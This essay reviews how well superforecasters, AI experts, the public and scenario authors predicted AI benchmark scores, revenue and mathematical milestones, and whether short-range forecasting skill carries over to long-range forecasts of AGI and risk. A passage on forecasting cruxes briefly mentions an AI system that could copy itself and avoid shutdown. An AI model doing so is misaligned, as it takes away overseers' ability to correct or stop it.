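By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
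| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, giving them probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. But the four results are closer to one observation than to four, because the same development raised them all: large language models became much better at reasoning. One observation favours the experts by perhaps 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

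On the Olympiad question, the experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups did far worse than if they had simply said 50%. The experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 (lower is better).

The experts' advantage disappeared across all 38 questions combined. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This was partly because experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000, but the machines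 captured about 10,000.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were closer to the truth about AI but further from it about climate technology. AI researchers may have known something about AI that the superforecasters didn't. But specialists may simply tend to expect their own technology to do well, which would also explain both results.

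The tournament also compared people with two mechanical rules. One assumes that nothing will change and the other extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of them, though they easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which duly failed to happen, or quantities that move slowly. A rule of no change would have done very badly on the four AI questions, so it must have earned its good score elsewhere. For the same reason, a participant's overall score reveals rather little about how well that person predicts AI. (It was also unrelated to what the person believed about long-run risks.)

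Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Clemen and Winkler's result explains why, since the forecasters shared a large error that averaging could not remove. Nearly everyone's forecast for the Olympiad was too low, and any average of 2.3% and 8.6% would still have been far too low.

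Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician and machine learning researcher, ran forecasting contests on AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary of the results, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, as in the tournament, and had considered some of the actual scores very unlikely. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the combined forecast on Metaculus were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, had the largest errors. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

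### When forecasters got test scores right

Forecasts of AI test scores can be reasonably accurate. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people did. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, compares their median answers with what happened.

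| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
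| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters overestimated AI's score on one of five tests. They clearly underestimated it on Cybench, somewhat underestimated it on OSWorld, and were nearly exact on the other two. A sceptic might have expected them to exaggerate, since most were early in their careers and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

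The overall FrontierMath forecast of 40% was so accurate partly because forecasts that were too low and too high offset each other, so it makes forecasters look better than they were. Before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome. Afterwards it was about 10% above, because people overreacted to o3.

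The forecasters judged their own uncertainty fairly well overall. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The share of ranges that contained it was 87% on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and only 58% on revenue. The average across all seven questions was about 77%, close to the 80% expected from a well-calibrated group.

Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date: it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But this error explains only a small part of the gap. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, whereas it actually grew 4.8 times.

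The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise and a 65% chance that the level for model autonomy would, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance to a rise in the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also rose. Many had argued, reasonably, that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat. They overlooked that a model could also reach the level by substantially helping someone with basic training.

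### The expert panel's forecasts

LEAP, the panel whose median date for AGI is 2050, has predicted AI test scores less accurately than the AI Digest's readers. It began in mid-2025 with 339 experts, according to Tetlock and Karger's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which Todd reports was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's readers had made their forecast more than six months before Todd, with less evidence, and had expected 40% by the end of 2025. So the choice of forecasters made more difference than the additional evidence did.

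LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of hard programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on its hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

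This test has only 15 problems, though, and GPT-5.2's 33% means that it solved five of them. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that at least one AI system could solve. The forecast was too low by either count, but five years overstates how far the panel misjudged AI's programming ability.

The panel's latest forecasts concern METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model managed tasks of about 1.5 hours. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress that experts and superforecasters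 had expected over more than eight months had happened within three weeks. The panelists made these forecasts when they already had good reason to know that earlier ones had been too low.

Superforecasters no longer always predict slower AI progress than experts do. Their median forecast for when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' and nine years earlier than the public's.

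### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI could solve a long-standing problem of this kind. Their median answer was 27 years in October 2023, or about 2050, and in December 2024 it was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the equations for fluid flow, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

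A median forecast of 2054 still leaves some chance of the event happening by 2026. If the researchers had thought it equally likely in every year, a median 30 years away would imply about a 4.5% chance within two years. Other forecasters were hardly more confident. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, even though they also counted solutions that people found with substantial help from AI. Todd, who expected fast progress, gave 7% by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy".

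The researchers in 2023 were also wrong about the order in which AI would learn things. VentureBeat lists the tasks they expected to take longest. Out of 39, only four had a median of more than ten years:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it (12 years)
- wiring a new house (17 years)
- proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years)
- solving a Millennium-type problem (27 years)

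The task that experts expected AI to master last seems to have taken less than three years. Anyone who estimates when superhuman AI will arrive has to guess which abilities will come last, and these experts guessed badly.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters with very short timelines have also made checkable predictions. The scenario *AI 2027* contains many figures for 2025. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded them the following February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on preliminary data.

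The AI 2027 scenario's predictions missed in both directions. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted. The company's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The forecasters judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace.

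Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the overall figure depends on how they combine the parts. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They prefer the lower, less flattering figures, so self-interest is probably not the main problem. The grade for time horizons depended on an error in the curve they had published. Time horizons were moving at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model.

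Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard*, an independent assessment, rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four, presumably including the most important ones, are undecided.

### Which group did best

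Todd compared how well several groups predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd found that what the company heads expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

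Some of his evidence comes from company revenues, which need rechecking. He reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Axios (2026) then revealed in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full. If the July total included some of this overcounting, the true total may have been below $90 billion. But by September Anthropic had about $65 billion and OpenAI's corrected figure was about $50 billion, for a total of about $115 billion, so the superforecasters' estimate was still too low.

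*AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. The comparison uses Anthropic's revenue, so the correction to OpenAI's figure doesn't affect it. Anthropic also counts partners' sales in full, but its revenue would have to be more than 40% lower to fall below the forecast. Todd, by contrast, now thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

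### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton drew a conclusion about a whole occupation from a prediction about one task, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses.

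Driverless cars have taken longer to arrive than forecasters expected. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in each car.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps score of the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had failed:

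- Hinton's, on radiologists
- Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- that of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- that of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, where Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42.

One success in five sounds much worse than Todd's description of company leaders as slightly too optimistic, mostly because of how the predictions are scored. If someone predicts that something will take six months and it takes twelve, a grader who checks deadlines records a failure, although the forecast was only six months off. A researcher who predicts 2054 for something that happens in 2026 is off by 28 years but never misses a deadline. Counting missed deadlines therefore penalizes people for predicting dates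 that are too early, but not for predicting dates that are too late. The ledger also selects for the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

Todd's rule is limited because he derived it from a year and a half of unusually fast progress. It would not have made Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis within a year accurate. The robotaxis took more than six years to begin, and there are still far fewer than a million.

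Vague predictions are also hard to grade. The ledger marks Altman's forecast about agents in the workforce as a failure. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 AI systems would "function more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this as fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's programming agent. Both verdicts are defensible because neither prediction specified how many agents, or how much work, would count as success.

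The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes yearly predictions with clear outcomes. It has graded 69 of its forecasts for the years since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts didn't include probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the 48% hit rate is good. That rate would be excellent if the predicted events were unlikely, but poor if they were nearly certain.

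Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated what it would be able to do. If someone had told them early in 2025 that AI would solve hundreds of important open problems in mathematics within two years, many would probably have raised their economic forecasts too, making them less accurate. Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful as slowly as people with long timelines predict. The main exception is AI revenue, which grew faster than almost everyone expected.

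### How far to correct the next forecast

Forecasters have tended to expect slower AI progress than occurred, so on similar questions it is sensible to expect faster progress than they predict. For example, if LEAP's experts predict next year's best score on a new mathematics test with checkable answers, it is reasonable to expect a higher score.

Past forecasting errors don't show how much to correct forecasts of AGI, because different errors imply very different dates. LEAP's median date for AGI was 24 years away when the panel gave it. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached 94% in 13 months, four or five times as fast as expected. Dividing LEAP's 24 years by four or five would bring AGI forward to 2031 or 2032. Researchers' forecasts for a Millennium-type problem seem to have been out by a factor of about 17, which would put AGI in 2027. Progress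 has been at 75% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, and correcting for that would turn 24 years into 32 and put AGI in 2058.

Readers can learn more by asking why the forecasts failed. Todd identifies two mistakes of his own. One was to assume in early 2025 that progress might fall back to its slower pre-2024 rate. The other was to expect low test scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when steady progress tends to multiply them. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects 12% to follow 10% will guess far too low.

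The first mistake bears on AGI, since faster progress in general should bring it closer. The second applies only to percentage scores on tests, and AGI is not measured by such a score. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. A reader who moves Todd's newer forecasts earlier because of his older errors would be repeating a correction Todd has already made.

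Early success in mathematics also may not bring AGI forward at all. AGI in LEAP's sense has to cover every desk job, so it arrives only when AI has the last of the necessary abilities. Suppose researchers expected AI to master mathematics in 2050 and some other ability, such as managing a long project with unclear goals, in 2045. If AI masters mathematics in 2026 instead, the expected date for AGI moves from 2050 to 2045. But if they expected the other ability in 2055, the date for AGI stays at 2055. Researchers who thought mathematics would come last should therefore shorten their timelines, while those who expected a different ability to come last have less reason to.

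The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A reader who trusts the two groups equally would estimate 5%. Her estimate rises to 6.7% if she counts the four AI outcomes as a single observation that favours the experts by 2.5 to 1, and assumes that people who predicted test scores better will also predict AGI better. Even if she ignored the superforecasters completely, she would only reach 9%. She may well think 9% is too low given what has happened since 2022, but then she is relying on her own reading of that evidence rather than on the forecasters' record.

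## Does a good short-term record make a long-range forecast credible?

A good record on short-range questions makes a forecaster's long-range forecasts more credible if the same skill produces both. Sometimes it does. Specialists in nuclear weapons predicted quite accurately which countries would acquire them over the next 25 years. But specialists in border disputes did no better than other people at predicting border changes. And in a 2022 tournament, people's short-range accuracy was unrelated to their beliefs about AI risk by 2100.

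### When experience leads to good judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed about expert intuition for much of their careers. Klein studied experts with good intuitions, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman studied professionals who were confident and wrong. In a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people learn from practice only if they get immediate and accurate feedback.

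Nurses in intensive care for newborns have both plenty of practice and reliable signs to learn from. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, including some that had never appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders also get plenty of practice, but it helps them much less, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

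An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would perform, and the feeling persisted even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another, and Kahneman and Klein think this is usual. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail.

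Even skilled experts may do no better than a simple rule. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as success at college and whether offenders would return to crime. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

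A later experiment by Lewis Goldberg helps explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test. He then used each clinician's weights as a formula to classify new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were copied from. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same answer for the same case.

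### Political experts and superforecasters

The political scientist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known tests of expert forecasting. In his Expert Political Judgment project, specialists predicted political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. They were barely more accurate in their own fields than people from other fields, and they had trouble beating a simple rule that projected past frequencies.

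Kahneman and Klein concluded from this that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends too much on accidents. They argued that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

This conclusion went further than the evidence, because very few of the project's forecasts for more than five years ahead had come due by then. The longer forecasts were less accurate than the shorter ones, but *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that the drop was smaller than people often assume.

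Tetlock's later work showed that some people forecast much better than others. In 2011 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a four-year contest run by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the contest involved more than 25,000 forecasters. Tetlock and Mellers picked out the top 2% of their volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. These teams won easily, even against the intelligence agencies' own analysts.

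Any group chosen for high scores includes some people who were only lucky and who tend to fall back towards the average in the next round. The superforecasters kept outperforming others, so skill must have accounted for much of their success. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for their combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, so the superforecasters' error was a quarter smaller.

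However, most of the contest's questions ran for only one to six months, and the organisers worded them so that the answers would be clear. Superforecasters have therefore shown skill at short-term, well-defined questions. People who ask them about AI in 2050 are hoping that this skill extends to longer-range, less clearly defined ones.

### How AI forecasting compares

Forecasters of AI test scores are in a fairly good position to learn, because scores have followed trends for years and forecasts can be checked within months. Todd, for example, found two mistakes in his early forecasts, corrected them, and improved.

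Researchers who build AI systems get even faster feedback on their experiments. They find out within days or weeks whether one worked, so they may have excellent intuitions about which to run. But they can't use that feedback to check their forecasts of when AI will surpass people at everything. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the thousands of researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting. Like the weather forecasters who struggle with hail, these researchers may be experts in their own work but amateurs at forecasting AI progress, even though the two tasks look closely related.

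Some of the feedback on long-range forecasts is also misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was usually right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease himself. Forecasters who doubt that superhuman AI is near get milder misleading feedback, because each year without it seems to prove them right.

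The environment may not stay regular either. Trends in computing power and test scores give forecasters reliable clues as long as the process behind them continues. If AI takes over much of AI research, the trends could steepen, and forecasters who learned from the old trends would have no experience of the new process and no practice at predicting such a change.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

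Tetlock also collected much longer-range forecasts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares specialists in each subject with the other participants, and both groups with two simple rules. One rule predicts no change. The other assigns every country a probability equal to the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance.

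| Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other participants | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Rule: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Rule: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

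In forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists easily beat both rules and the other participants. The border specialists also beat the rules, but by the same margin as everyone else.

Scores get worse with distance partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up by the same team, avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The nuclear specialists' score barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the other participants' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On questions about borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

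The follow-up adopts political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when events are regular, but not so regular that everyone can predict them. To build a bomb, a country needs particular technical means and leaders with reasons to want one, so a specialist can check for both. Borders change for too many different reasons for anyone to have a similar checklist.

This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but there isn't much of it. Only three of the countries changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan tested its weapons just after India did in 1998, so even these three cases were not independent. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, slightly more than the other participants did, and it didn't. Tetlock had also chosen things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance,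 and AI has changed much faster than the list of nuclear powers.

The 1997 participants also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave this a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other participants gave 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon in that time, so the specialists scored better. If nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

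The specialists' better record doesn't help us choose between the two groups' long-range forecasts, because those forecasts are almost the same: 29% and 30% within 50 years, and 40% and 42% within 100.

Tetlock and colleagues also used a test that doesn't require waiting, which is whether a person's forecasts for different periods fit together. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, its probability of happening at least once in T periods is

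1 − (1 − f)^T.

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 63% chance of happening within a century. Participants who saw a real chance of an event within five years mostly raised their estimates too little for later dates.

The same check works for AI forecasts. A forecaster who gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years, and the same chance in each later five-year period if it hasn't arrived yet, should give it a 67% chance of arriving within 25 years. If she says only 40%, she must believe that the chance will fall after the first five years, and she should be able to explain why, perhaps by arguing that investment will slow. If her numbers are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, though consistent numbers can be wrong too.

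### Old forecasts of technology

Open Philanthropy also paid for a review of old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts on technology, population, the economy and other subjects, taken from reports published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins could determine the outcomes of 435. She usually counted a forecast as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. By this standard, 35% succeeded.

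The success rate barely changed with the length of the forecast. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the standard was more lenient for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could be off by at most three years and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast could be off by nine, so we would expect equal success rates if errors grew in proportion to the length of the forecast.

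In her firm's earlier work, which included shorter-range technology forecasts, the time horizon did affect accuracy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found a statistically significant effect only for the forecasting method and the time horizon. Technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones.

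In Mullins's review, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time. This gap is weaker support for Meehl than it looks, because the two groups of forecasts covered different subjects. Half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND study, and some of those were very vague. One predicted that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, a description that could fit the bazookas soldiers had been using since 1942.

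Computers have been easier to forecast than most technologies. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel later rated fewer than half of these forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Albright attributes this to the fact that the technologies behind computers and communication were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

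That is encouraging for the parts of an AI forecast that depend on cheaper computing, but less so for claims about intelligence. The 1964 RAND study also predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Open Philanthropy gives this as an example of a forecast that can't be graded, because it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

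### Do accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

A more direct test of whether skill carries over is to see what the best short-range forecasters believe about the long run. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made this possible by asking the same people about both. Its planners knew this would be difficult. Shortly before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of such risks get slow feedback and that it is hard to find short-range questions that can stand in for long-range ones.

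In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers, and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore can't use the scores to tell whether people who worry about AI are better or worse forecasters than people who don't.

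But 38 questions measure skill poorly, which would hide a modest relationship. Suppose the true correlation between lasting skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3, and only a fifth of the variation in people's scores comes from lasting skill, with the rest due to luck. Researchers could then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. They could easily miss it, because with 169 participants, luck alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.27, which they would probably have noticed. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong relationship, but weak evidence against a modest one.

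The participants were also all unusually capable, since the organisers had recruited only superforecasters and experts. Height is less closely related to scoring among professional basketball players than in the general population, because short people rarely become professionals. The tournament's participants were similarly selected, so we can't use its results to determine whether they are better judges of the long run than ordinary people are.

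Participants' short-range forecasts were also too similar for scoring to reveal much. According to the tournament report that the institute released with *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the people most and least worried about AI disagreed widely about extinction but largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions. If both groups make the same forecasts for 2024, that year's events can't show which group is the better guide to later risks.

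Even if skill carried over, it might not show up as a correlation between short-term accuracy and long-range forecasts. Suppose the true risk is 5%. The accurate forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so the correlation is zero, although the accurate forecasters are much closer to the truth. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether accurate forecasters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do.

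Finally, the institute compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, which are a poor guide to when someone expects superhuman AI. Someone who expects it in 2030 may be less worried that it will kill everyone than someone who expects it in 2090. The tournament's next group of questions, due in 2030, includes some on AGI itself. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy over two years, eight years and eventually almost 30, which would be a much better test of whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

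### Looking for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The median worried expert gave 25%.

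The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert 31. At the end, the sceptics' estimate was 0.12% and the worried experts' was 20%. The estimates had moved only slightly, and only partly because of the debate. Of six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

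They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. Each participant proposed events that would either happen or not by 2030, then estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if it happened and if it didn't. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement.

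An example based on Rosenberg and colleagues' figures shows why even a very informative question would do so little. In it, a worried expert and a sceptic both give some event a 20% chance.

| | Before | If it happens (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert's estimate of the risk | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic's estimate of the risk | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 2.8 | 29.3 |

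The gap between the two sides will shrink to 2.8 if the event happens and grow to 29.3 if it doesn't. Both sides give the event a 20% chance, so the average gap they should expect is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24, the same as it is now. People who give an event the same probability can never expect its outcome to bring them closer on average, however much it would change their minds. To shrink the gap, organisers need events to which the two sides give different probabilities, but in the tournament the two sides mostly agreed about the near future.

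They also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried expert gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force that decides what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

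Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried experts came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the fact that many large animals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. Events before 2030 can show who predicts the near future better, but they can't easily show whether the history of institutions or the history of species is the better guide to superhuman AI.

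### When skill could carry over

A short-term record best supports a long-range forecast when intermediate milestones link the two. Observers must be able to check whether each milestone was met, and the forecaster must say in advance how each result would change the final forecast.

Two forecasters might both give superhuman AI a 30% chance within five years, and both give a 50% chance that AI will complete several-week software projects on its own by the end of next year. The first would raise her 30% to 50% if this happens and lower it to 10% if it doesn't, while the second would move only to 32% or 28%. They will get the same score on the milestone, but the second forecaster's skill in predicting it is little evidence for his 30%, because that forecast hardly depends on the outcome.

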